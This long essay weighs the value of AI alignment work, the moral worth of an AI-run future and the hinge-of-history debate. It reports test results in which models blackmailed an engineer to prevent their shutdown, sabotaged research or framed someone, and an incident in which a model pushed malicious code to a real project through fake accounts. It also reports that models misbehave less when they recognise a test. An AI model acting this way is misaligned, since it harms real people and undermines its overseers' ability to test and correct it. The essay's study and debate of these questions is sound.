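Some of the best evidence that alignment work helps comes from testing models in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model acting as an agent in an invented company might discover that blackmailing an engineer would prevent its shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

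The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Another set of transcripts, in which users faced the dilemmas and the AI advised them, worked as well as the best of the direct training with a twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers instead used advice that Claude hadn't rewritten to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about that statement and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

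Training a model on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test could also make the problem look solved when it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

AI can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test training methods for ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and the agents' methods also worked on larger models. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training on other tasks. An extra human researcher may soon add little to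 work that benchmarks can score and be much more useful on other safety problems.

Anthropic's own researchers are less encouraging about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when acting as agents. Kutasov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since some of the methods they tested carried over from one kind of test to another but the most obvious one didn't.

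Researchers could rely less on a model's behaviour if they understood what goes on inside it. Lindsey's team once aimed for a complete understanding, but now works on problems where it can help within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps.

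### What good behaviour in a test proves

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer.

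The institute replayed the scenario for a follow-up report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often, although it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but more often remarked that they were in a test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

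Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, but attacks in 20% of other cases. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure an attack rate of 10%. If its successor recognises 90% of tests but otherwise behaves the same way, they will measure 2%. The successor will look five times safer even though it is just as dangerous.

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't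 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

If models are safe only because their abilities are limited, that protection will disappear as they improve. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, explains that an AI has to behave well even in situations where going rogue would succeed. Researchers can't safely test it in such situations, so they have to infer how it would behave from cases where it couldn't have taken over. Christiano told Patel that better grading and fewer loopholes in training should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI itself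 will work out a solution.

### Faster AI, and work that companies would do anyway

Alignment work can also speed up AI. Christiano's training from human feedback was meant to help with alignment, but it also turned language models into products people wanted to use, which attracted money for building stronger ones. Agents that can find training methods to improve a safety score could presumably do the same for a capability score. For example, if a project removed 1% of the risk but brought dangerous AI a month closer, and everyone else's preparations would have removed 2% of the risk in that month, the project would make takeover more likely. Tests and better security are less likely to speed up AI, and discoveries of misbehaviour have already slowed OpenAI down.

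The commercial value of safety work also makes it harder to tell how much an altruist adds. Companies have their own reason to do some of this work, since customers don't want an assistant that blackmails them. Huxiu reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that its safety research is commercially valuable, and that one of its methods reduced the data needed for later alignment training by a factor of roughly 10 to 60. If a donor pays for a technique that a company would have developed six months later, the donation makes the technique available six months sooner. That could be decisive if dangerous AI arrives during those six months, but otherwise it may change very little.

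Companies have less reason to deal with a failure that does them no harm until AI is powerful enough to take over. They also bear the full cost of delaying a product, while everyone, including their competitors, benefits from the lower risk. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Without altruistic funding, companies would probably keep fixing the faults that customers notice. Independent evaluation and research on hidden misalignment look more likely to suffer, though governments also fund some of this work.

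The largest effect might come from persuading a few companies to slow down. Christiano thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he expects to take months, possibly a year. According to Constantin, he also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He admits that few people share his position. An outside donor also has no direct say in whether the companies slow down.

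### Risk or tractability?

Tractability is more uncertain than risk. The estimates of P are crude, but most of those above lie between a few percent and about a half, and P can't exceed 100%. The fraction of the risk that an extra project removes could be a thousandth or a millionth, or even negative if the project mostly speeds up AI. Researchers can measure a fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test set at a fictional company, but nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of takeover.

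## Would a future run by AI be worse than one run by humans?

Lowering the chance of an AI takeover improves the long-run future only if AI rule would be worse than what humans would otherwise have produced. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would end civilisation, which is a clear loss to anyone who values it. After a takeover, an AI civilisation would probably remain, and it isn't obvious how good or bad that would be.

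### Replacement civilisations

If an asteroid killed all humans but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If no species did, his essay for Forethought puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at roughly 50%. On this view, preventing human extinction affects who lives in this part of the universe more than whether anyone does.

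Suppose the chance that another species rebuilds civilisation is also exactly 50%. The chance that nobody ever replaces humanity is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Write V for the long-run value of a human-run future, and assume that either replacement would be just as good. Extinction costs V but brings an expected 0.75V in return, so the net loss is

V − 0.75V = 0.25V

and preventing extinction has only a quarter of the long-run value it first appeared to have. This ignores delay. A species that took 200 million years to evolve would miss much of the Earth's habitable lifetime, which matters a good deal if civilisation stays here and very little if it spreads through space for trillions of years.

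After a takeover, an AI civilisation has already replaced the human one. If it is certain to continue, and is as good in expectation as a human civilisation, the long-run value of preventing takeover is V − V = 0. A little value remains if the AI systems might kill everyone and then collapse. With a 10% chance of that, and the same odds of replacement afterwards, 2.5% of the original value would be left.

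MacAskill uses this result against people who think that preventing extinction is the only reliable way to affect the distant future. If it's hopeless to predict which inhabited futures will be better, preventing takeover is no more reliable than trying to improve political institutions. Anyone who thinks takeover would be bad in the long run has judged that one inhabited future would be worse than another. MacAskill suspects that most readers do think takeover would be bad, but he sees no strong reason for having a view on that and none on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

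One possible reason is that human-run futures resemble each other far more than any of them resembles an AI-run one. MacAskill replies that human-run futures probably still vary dramatically in value. But people may not know in advance which of two very different futures is better. A person could therefore, without contradiction, be confident about AI rule and have no idea which of the two superpowers would rule better, though they would still need a reason for that confidence.

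The value of averting an AI takeover depends heavily on this judgement. If a human-run civilisation would be worth V in the long run and an AI civilisation kV, averting a takeover is worth (1 − k)V. The table compares this with the 0.25V from averting extinction.

| Value of the AI civilisation | Long-run value of averting takeover | Compared with averting extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5V | −0.5V | Harmful instead of helpful |
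| V | 0 | No long-run value |
| 0.75V | 0.25V | Equally valuable |
| 0.5V | 0.5V | Twice as valuable |
| 0 | V | Four times as valuable |
| −0.5V | 1.5V | Six times as valuable |

A worthless AI civilisation would be four times as bad as extinction because it would also keep out the other species and aliens who might have replaced humanity, assuming they couldn't dislodge it. The last row describes a civilisation worse than an empty universe, which could arise if AI systems that didn't care about suffering found it useful to create vast numbers of suffering minds.

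### Could misaligned AI be valuable in itself?

Barnett (2020) thinks that effective altruists have neglected the possibility that k is close to or above 1. He makes the argument in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread whose posts on this subject date from 2024. It is aimed mainly at total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it, and so have no built-in reason to prefer humans. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, AI systems count only if they feel it. If it consists of satisfied preferences, they might count even without being conscious.

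Barnett expects AI systems to be conscious, since he finds it plausible that consciousness depends on physical processes that machines could share. Consciousness may have evolved more than once, since many people believe octopuses are conscious and their last common ancestor with humans was probably something like a flatworm. Barnett also expects AI systems to learn human social and moral concepts from the human writing in their training data. He would be content to give such systems some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values.

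He also thinks humans set a low standard. They run factory farms, and few are utilitarians. Most people would rather preserve wild habitats than intervene to help the animals in them, and many prefer small, rich populations to large ones. AI systems might lack these preferences, want larger populations, and fit more valuable experience into each unit of matter. In a later exchange, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he estimated a more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%, chance that alignment work is harmful from a total utilitarian viewpoint.

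Barnett calls an AI system "unaligned" whenever it doesn't share its creator's or user's preferences. He compares such systems to employees, who want different things from their employer but are usually docile and fit into the surrounding culture. He thinks they will probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing governments. One critic replied that this might amount to saying that alignment had gone fairly well. Barnett's case is therefore weaker for systems that seize control against everyone's wishes. Training would have failed to make those systems docile, so they would probably also have less of the kindness that developers had tried to instil.

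Paul Christiano had raised a similar question in a 2018 essay about when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He distinguished between a moral patient, whose interests matter for their own sake, and a good successor, to whom humanity could happily leave the future. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a summary of the essay, compares AI with animals. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration because they can suffer, but someone can care about the suffering of tigers without wanting tigers to run the world. Even if Barnett is right that AI systems will be conscious, they may be poor successors, because their goals will determine how they use everything they control. Christiano thought people who would welcome any AI descendants were picturing something like children, when a self-running PepsiCo maximising profit across the galaxy was just as realistic.

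Christiano thought that an unaligned AI could be a good successor to humanity. In his thought experiment, developers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. These people might be decent even though nobody designed their goals. The developers could test this by checking whether the simulated people would be equally generous to another civilisation. Christiano still concluded that aligned AI would be preferable.

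His question also suggests a different kind of safety work. People could try to improve the AI systems that would take over if alignment failed, so that they would be better successors. This would raise k instead of lowering P, the probability of takeover. Suppose P is 10%, k is 0.2, and a project raises k to 0.21. The project adds 0.1 × 0.01 × V = 0.001V, as much as cutting P by an eighth of a percentage point. But hardly anybody has worked out what makes a good successor, so the project's effect on k would be even harder to estimate than the effect of alignment research on P.

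### Would anyone be trying to do good?

Barnett compares what humans and AI systems would consume, and asks whose total enjoyment would be greater. One critic in the same exchange thought this missed the main source of value. Over millions of years, the critic argued, some agents will probably try to create the best lives they can, and the critic expects them to produce far more value than economic activity creates as a by-product. The critic also considered present human behaviour a poor guide to how people would act after living that long and becoming far more intelligent.

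To see how much this matters, imagine that resources which someone deliberately devotes to creating good lives produce 1,000 times as much value as resources used for anything else. If humans devote 10% of their resources to it and AI systems devote 1%, then for every 100 units of resources the totals are

humans: 10 × 1,000 + 90 × 1 = 10,090

AI systems: 1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1 = 1,099

so k is about 0.11. If AI systems also devoted 10%, k would be 1. What either group did with the rest would hardly affect the answer.

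Barnett disputes the multiplier. He sees no reason why happiness created selfishly should be worth less than happiness created altruistically, and an AI system could give itself extremely intense pleasure. But the critic's point is partly about how many happy beings there would be, since selfish agents have less reason to create others.

Even if the critic is right about the multiplier, AI systems might devote more resources to doing good than humans would. The critic expects thoughtful humans to agree more as they reflect and become more intelligent, and to reach conclusions that the critic would endorse. Barnett doubts this because he thinks there are many ways to reflect, most of which probably don't lead to the same place. He also asks why someone who is happy to let future humans do the reflecting would object to AI systems doing it, if both would reach the same conclusions. The critic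 would be happy with AI systems doing it in that case, but less happy if the conclusions depended heavily on who did the reflecting.

Another commenter argued that Barnett's arguments could be reversed. AI systems might lack the human intuitions that support utilitarianism as well as the ones that conflict with it. They might care more about reproduction than humans do, but they might also care less, since a large majority of people have at least one child. The commenter thought there was a strong chance that misaligned AI would entirely lack some of the features that lead humans to care about others' wellbeing, such as feeling pleasure and pain. Barnett replied that the two sides of these comparisons weren't equal and that the commenter had left out the best arguments for a difference.

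Neither side has much evidence. The commenter agreed that alignment work could plausibly be harmful on a total utilitarian view, but didn't think this uncertainty justified opposing a slowdown. The critic who expected most value to come from deliberate effort admitted that the existing arguments for human control were relatively weak, and found this embarrassing because so many longtermists work on AI risk.

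Alignment work can have positive expected value even if there is a substantial chance that it is harmful. Suppose there is a 35% chance that an AI civilisation would be 1.5 times as good as a human-run one and a 65% chance that it would be a fifth as good. Its expected value would be 0.655 times that of the human-run civilisation, so averting takeover would still be worth about a third of the value of a human-run future. For averting takeover to have no expected value, the AI civilisation would have to be about 2.5 times as good, rather than 1.5 times, in the 35% case. Barnett's point about valuable experience per unit of matter suggests that it could be, but a human-run civilisation might create such minds too.

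### What humans would otherwise produce

Human values would also change without a takeover. As a very crude model, if each generation kept 95% of what the previous one cared about, 36% would remain after 20 generations, or around 600 years, and less than 1% after 100. Barnett's comparison with children suggests that people who accept this kind of replacement should worry less about AI.

Human descendants, unlike AI systems, inherit bodies that feel pain, and most grow up in families that teach them to care about others. Their values could drift a long way and still have more in common with present values than an AI system's would. AI systems learn from human writing, but developers then reward them for completing tasks, which might give them goals that no human culture has had. If lock-in is two generations away, human values would still have about 90% of their present content by then, on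 the same invented numbers, so it would matter a great deal whether humans or AI systems were in charge.

However, similarity to present values is a poor measure of how good a future is. A Jamaican planter in 1780 would probably have seen the abolition of slavery as a disaster. If moral progress requires changes that people today would dislike, a future that preserved their values could be much worse than one that didn't.

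Humans could also do much worse than drift. MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that people who become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, and that a dictator might torture enemies for entertainment. V is an average over all the futures humans might produce, including such a dictatorship. If safety work prevented takeover but made it easier for one person to rule through obedient machines, it would lower V as well as P.

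Mistreating AI systems could also lower V. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting misaligned ones threaten humanity. For example, keeping a conscious system confined, monitored and unable to refuse work may reduce the risk of takeover but harm the system. Doing this to trillions of minds might resemble factory farming on a much larger scale. Someone who shares Barnett's view that AI systems will probably be conscious therefore has a reason to prefer safety methods that don't harm them.

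### Handing over by choice

If humans stay in control, they can hand power to AI later if that turns out to be a good idea, but AI systems that have taken over may never hand it back. In a reply to Barnett, Emre Kaplan wrote that people should take time to learn first because AI will probably change the world irreversibly. Kaplan thought a 2% better chance of reaching utopia instead of mediocrity mattered far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

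Barnett asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution for the same reason. Another commenter answered that it might have been, if people at the time could have used what they learned. The commenter added that a good outcome in hindsight doesn't show that caution would have been a mistake. Garfinkel saw no obvious way for his Englishman of 1780 to use such knowledge. Delaying AI has more promise if researchers can use the time to test AI systems and identify their goals.

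The case for handing decisions to AI has become more ambitious since Barnett's posts. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because it could be wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people. The blogger thinks nearly all of the future's potential value depends on getting hard moral questions right. For example, some philosophers think adding any happy life makes the world better, while others think the life must be happy enough to pass some threshold. The first group might consider a world full of barely happy people ideal, and the second might consider it worse than an empty one.

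Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a sensible compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. The blogger expects that if humans stay in charge, no moral theory will guide the world, and guesses that such a world would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value. If these guesses are right, human rule is a very low standard for AI to beat.

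They don't make takeover any more attractive, though. The blogger would hand over only to AI systems that people had strong evidence were aligned and had tested on less important decisions, and that were willing to change their values in response to good arguments. Take the best world as worth 1 and an unguided one as worth 0.01. If human control offers even a 10% chance of a successful handover, and otherwise leads to an unguided world, its expected value is

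0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

which is about eleven times what a takeover would be worth if it also led to an unguided world. On these numbers, someone who thinks humans will run the future badly should still care a great deal about preventing takeover, because it would probably end the chance to choose a better successor. But they should also worry about safety measures that would keep humans in charge permanently. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term efforts to prevent a handover for this reason.

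### The people alive at the time

An AI takeover could kill billions of people or leave them powerless, and that would be terrible even if the AI systems later built something wonderful. Someone who steals a house and takes better care of it than its owner did has still wronged the owner. Barnett thinks alignment research is clearly valuable for people alive now, since aligned AI would serve their interests. He opposes long delays to AI because he expects it to extend those people's lives. But he wrote in his quick takes that he probably wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction for a cure for ageing.

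If k were 1, these people's interests would still justify a lot of safety work, but the work would have about as much leverage as preventing any other disaster that did the same to them. Its value could be multiplied by millions of years only if the takeover also caused a lasting loss. For a total utilitarian, that loss has to come from the AI civilisation being worse than a human one. For people who value humanity's survival or self-government for its own sake, the takeover itself is a lasting loss, because every later generation of humans would either never exist or have no say in its own future. Barnett considers it arbitrary to value the species over the individuals in it. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same thread that few effective altruists are strict hedonistic utilitarians, and thought this was roughly enough to explain why more of them don't want to speed up AI.

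## Is this an unusually influential time to act?

Someone who expects AI to shape the distant future still has to choose when to spend their money. A dollar that earns 5% a year after inflation grows to about $17,000 in 200 years. An altruist who cares equally about people in every century gives up very little by waiting, because 200 years is a tiny part of a future that could last billions. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, adds that if investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, the altruist's share of the world's wealth also rises about sevenfold. He also counts recruiting other altruists as investment. Spending now makes sense only if a dollar can do far more good today than it will later.

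### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

Parfit hardly argued in print that this is an unusually influential time, but MacAskill describes two views that would support the claim. One is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, when people have gained the power to destroy themselves before gaining the wisdom not to. On this view, the danger will fall if they get through this period. The other is that some technology, most likely AI, will soon allow whoever controls it to lock in their values.

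MacAskill asks how influential a time is, because "important" is too vague to settle whether to spend or save. A time's influence is how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. This is close to leverage, but it leaves out the good people do by investing. Influence also depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed humanity's whole future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential. Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 may have been in the same position.

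MacAskill examines the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, out of an astronomically large number. This is bolder than Parfit's claim, which covered several centuries. The difference matters because if the best time to act is a hundred years away, people today should be saving for it.

### Two reasons for doubt

A civilisation that lasts a million years has 10,000 centuries, and only one can be the most influential. Before looking at any evidence, it seems natural to give each century the same chance, one in 10,000. MacAskill counts people instead of centuries and gets a much smaller chance. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance that any given person is among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion.

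Evidence can justify believing something very improbable. Any exact order of a shuffled deck of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people are right to believe the order they see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody had shuffled the deck. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning would explain it so easily. People notice current events more than equally important events in other ages, and those who want more work on existential risk have a motive to think the risk is high. Li Si made a similar claim about his own time more than two thousand years ago, when he told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

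The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Starting from a probability of one in 10,000, decisive evidence would raise it to only about 1%, and reaching 10% would take a factor of about 1,100. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be that strong. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) put the chance that this is the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made up.

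His other argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no idea how long humanity might last, and regarded slavery and torture as normal. MacAskill thinks it would clearly have been better for this person to pass money on to the present than to try to improve the distant future directly. He thinks the same is true, less obviously, of someone in 1920 or 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of creating future people became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. He argues that influence has grown mainly because knowledge has, and that knowledge should keep growing, so later generations should be able to do more good with each dollar.

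MacAskill also gives reasons why the present might be special. Humanity still lives on one planet, where one person can communicate with almost everyone and a given fortune is a larger share of all wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Growth is also unusually fast and can't stay that way. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If a few inventions will decide the future, a period of rapid invention is a likely time for them to appear. He thinks these are good reasons to expect the most influential people to live within the next few thousand years, but weak reasons to think they are alive today.

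### Is the prior right?

Ord objected to the equal odds in a comment on the 2019 post. He argued that early centuries should get more weight because an early extinction or permanent lock-in rules out a later one. He used Laplace's rule that if something hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be one in 2,002. But Ord counted lives instead of years. Since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, he got a prior of about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule.

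MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. The first person would have had to assume a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also admitted that the rule has the awkward implication that there was only a one in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without such an event.

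The 5% figure is therefore shaky, but Ord's objection doesn't depend on it. If humanity went extinct next century, it would be unsurprising if this century or the next had been the most influential. A prior that gives this century almost no chance of being the most influential therefore also gives extinction that soon almost no chance, before we consider any evidence about weapons or viruses.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply published in the journal *Analysis*, identifies the mathematical problem. The chance is 1/N if people know that N centuries remain. If they don't know N, they need the average of 1/N, which can be very different from one divided by the average N. Take a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that there are 10,000, including this one. The average number of centuries is about 9,000, and one divided by that is about 0.01%.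 But the average of 1/N is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%

which is about 900 times higher. In Mogensen's own example, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

MacAskill avoids this by asking only about worlds where humanity has a vast future, since those matter most to a longtermist. Mogensen responds that this changes the subject. Anyone who knew that humanity would survive for millions of years would have no reason to work on preventing extinction now, whereas Parfit considered this period critical because humanity might not survive it. William Kiely, a commenter on the 2019 post, pointed out that people whose civilisation ended early may have had the power to save it, which would have made them enormously influential even though they failed. MacAskill's own definition in the 2020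 paper supports Kiely, since a person who could have talked Hitler out of politics in 1910 and chose not to would count as highly influential.

Shlegeris (2020) argued in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that our being so early is what should surprise us. If trillions of trillions of people are still to come, being among the first 100 billion is already an extraordinary coincidence. Perhaps a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, so also being in the most influential century is only about ten times more surprising. On his view, someone who can't accept such coincidences should conclude that the future will be short or that the world is a simulation run by later people, not that early people have little influence.

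Shlegeris notes that the prior is also a strange argument for saving. If an early dollar can become $17,000, or far more over thousands of years, then early savers have opportunities that almost nobody else will ever have, which is the kind of special position the prior was supposed to rule out.

After these replies, the prior is still a useful warning to anyone who concludes that their own lifetime is the most influential time in history. But it gives a figure like one in 10,000 only if people have already ruled out an early end to civilisation, and much of the dispute is about whether they can.

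### Has influence really been growing?

The comparison with 1600 is convincing, but the more recent ones are less so. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the detailed case for lock-in, argued in the comments on the 2019 post that pioneers such as Turing and von Neumann had discussed the dangers of AI, and that people in the early twentieth century feared engineered plagues. He thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for an extra altruist to reduce long-run risks, because hardly anyone was trying. Starting a field achieves far more per person than expanding it by 1% later. MacAskill had written that an altruist a few decades ago wouldn't have thought of these risks, but conceded that this was too strong and "probably just wrong".

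Influence might then rise as people learn more and fall as others take the best opportunities. If Garfinkel's guess of fewer than a hundred people was right, someone who joined the field in 2018 may have had more influence than an equally able person who joins the much larger field in 2026, even though the second person knows far more about the systems involved.

Mogensen has the more basic complaint that the line between spending and investing isn't clear. MacAskill classes recruiting altruists as investment, yet he suggests that someone in 1600 who shaped the values of a religious institution might have had great direct influence. Much of the influence past people could have on the present went through the people they taught. Even a clear rise in the value of direct spending wouldn't favour saving if the value of investing had risen just as much. An altruist needs to know the difference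 in value between the two, but MacAskill's history covers only direct spending.

A better version of the argument for waiting is that people can work more usefully on AI risk when advanced AI is closer. Shlegeris agreed with this in 2020, so he favoured building a field that would be ready by then. He distinguished this from accumulating resources for perhaps billions of years without a particular plan for using them. Researchers in 2026 can experiment on capable models, so people who were waiting for that have less reason to keep waiting.

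### How long can savings wait?

A fund has to survive and keep its purpose to do any good. In the 2019 discussion, MacAskill doubted that the chance of losing a fund was as high as 2% a year. At that rate, a dollar invested at a 5% return would still have an expected value of about $300 after 200 years, counting a lost fund as worthless. If the chance of loss were 5% a year, the expected value would be about 60 cents. One commenter cited limited data suggesting that members' commitment to their original values had fallen by 11% a year in one group and 18% a year in another over five years, though they expected people who stayed longer to drift away more slowly. Another mentioned the Ford Foundation, which now promotes goals quite different from Henry Ford's.

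MacAskill thought altruists could do better than typical foundations by stating their values precisely and choosing successors very carefully. Benjamin Franklin left money to help apprentices start businesses, a purpose tied to the economy of his day. The goal of doing the most good should stay relevant for longer, although people can disagree about what it means, and some changes of mind will be improvements.

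AI makes very long waits harder to justify. If takeover or lock-in is ten years away, a dollar would grow to only $1.63 by then. If there is also a 10% chance each year of losing the opportunity to influence the outcome, the expected usable amount after ten years is about 57 cents. Waiting would then be better only if a dollar spent in ten years could do at least 1.8 times as much good as a dollar spent now. That is possible, since a crisis might suddenly make governments willing to act, or AI researchers might make safety work much cheaper. A donor could reasonably keep a reserve for such an opening, but it would grow for only a few years, not the two centuries needed to reach the $17,000.

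MacAskill's later work on AI also fits badly with a low prior. In 2020 he wrote that anyone who found the hinge claim hard to believe had to reject the story in which superintelligence determines everything that follows. In his 2025 Forethought essay on path-dependence, he argued that AI could let people preserve their values indefinitely, and estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future would fall by about a third this century. That is more than 3,000 times the 0.01% that each century would settle if 10,000 centuries had equal shares.

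He could still deny that this is the most influential time, since events may determine far more of the future than a dollar can change. Better-informed people in the future might also have more influence over the remaining two-thirds of the variance. But savers' money would have to survive this century's upheavals to reach them, and whoever holds power afterwards might not respect old property rights. The inductive argument therefore still supports learning more before making irreversible choices, but it gives much weaker support to keeping a fund closed until 2226.

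### What high risk does to the value of safety work

Whether this period is special also affects how much good safety work can do. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model that Ord had proposed to show a counterintuitive result: a higher risk of extinction does not always make it more valuable to reduce that risk.

Let each century of human life be worth v, and let humanity face the same chance r of extinction in every century. Nothing after extinction has any value. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the world is

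v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, which falls from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The value of the project is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out. If the risk is 20% a century, halving it for this century saves ten percentage points, and a surviving humanity can expect five centuries' worth of value, including this one. If the risk is 2%, halving it saves only one point, but a surviving humanity can expect 50 centuries' worth. Either reduction is worth half a century of human life. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v, the value of one century, because humanity faces the same danger again in the next. Similarly, in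 Grace's example of the laboratory leak, precautions that halve the monthly chance of a leak only delay it.

A pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker when projects remove a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be well below 0.1% a year, and that this would make addressing any particular risk significantly more valuable. But only people who think the danger is fairly low can make that argument.

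Thorstad also considers a case where centuries grow in value, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on. The project is then worth fv/r, so cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century at today's value. If value does not grow but the risk is cut by a tenth in every future century, the reduction is worth five-ninths of a century.

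Safety work can still be worth funding under these results. A project that removed a thousandth of this century's risk would be worth 0.001v, or about five weeks of life for everyone on Earth. But the model removes the multiplication by millions of years, which is the usual reason for thinking that safety work has vastly more leverage than anything else.

A pessimist can recover that only if the risk is temporary. The table shows Thorstad's figures for a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

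| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

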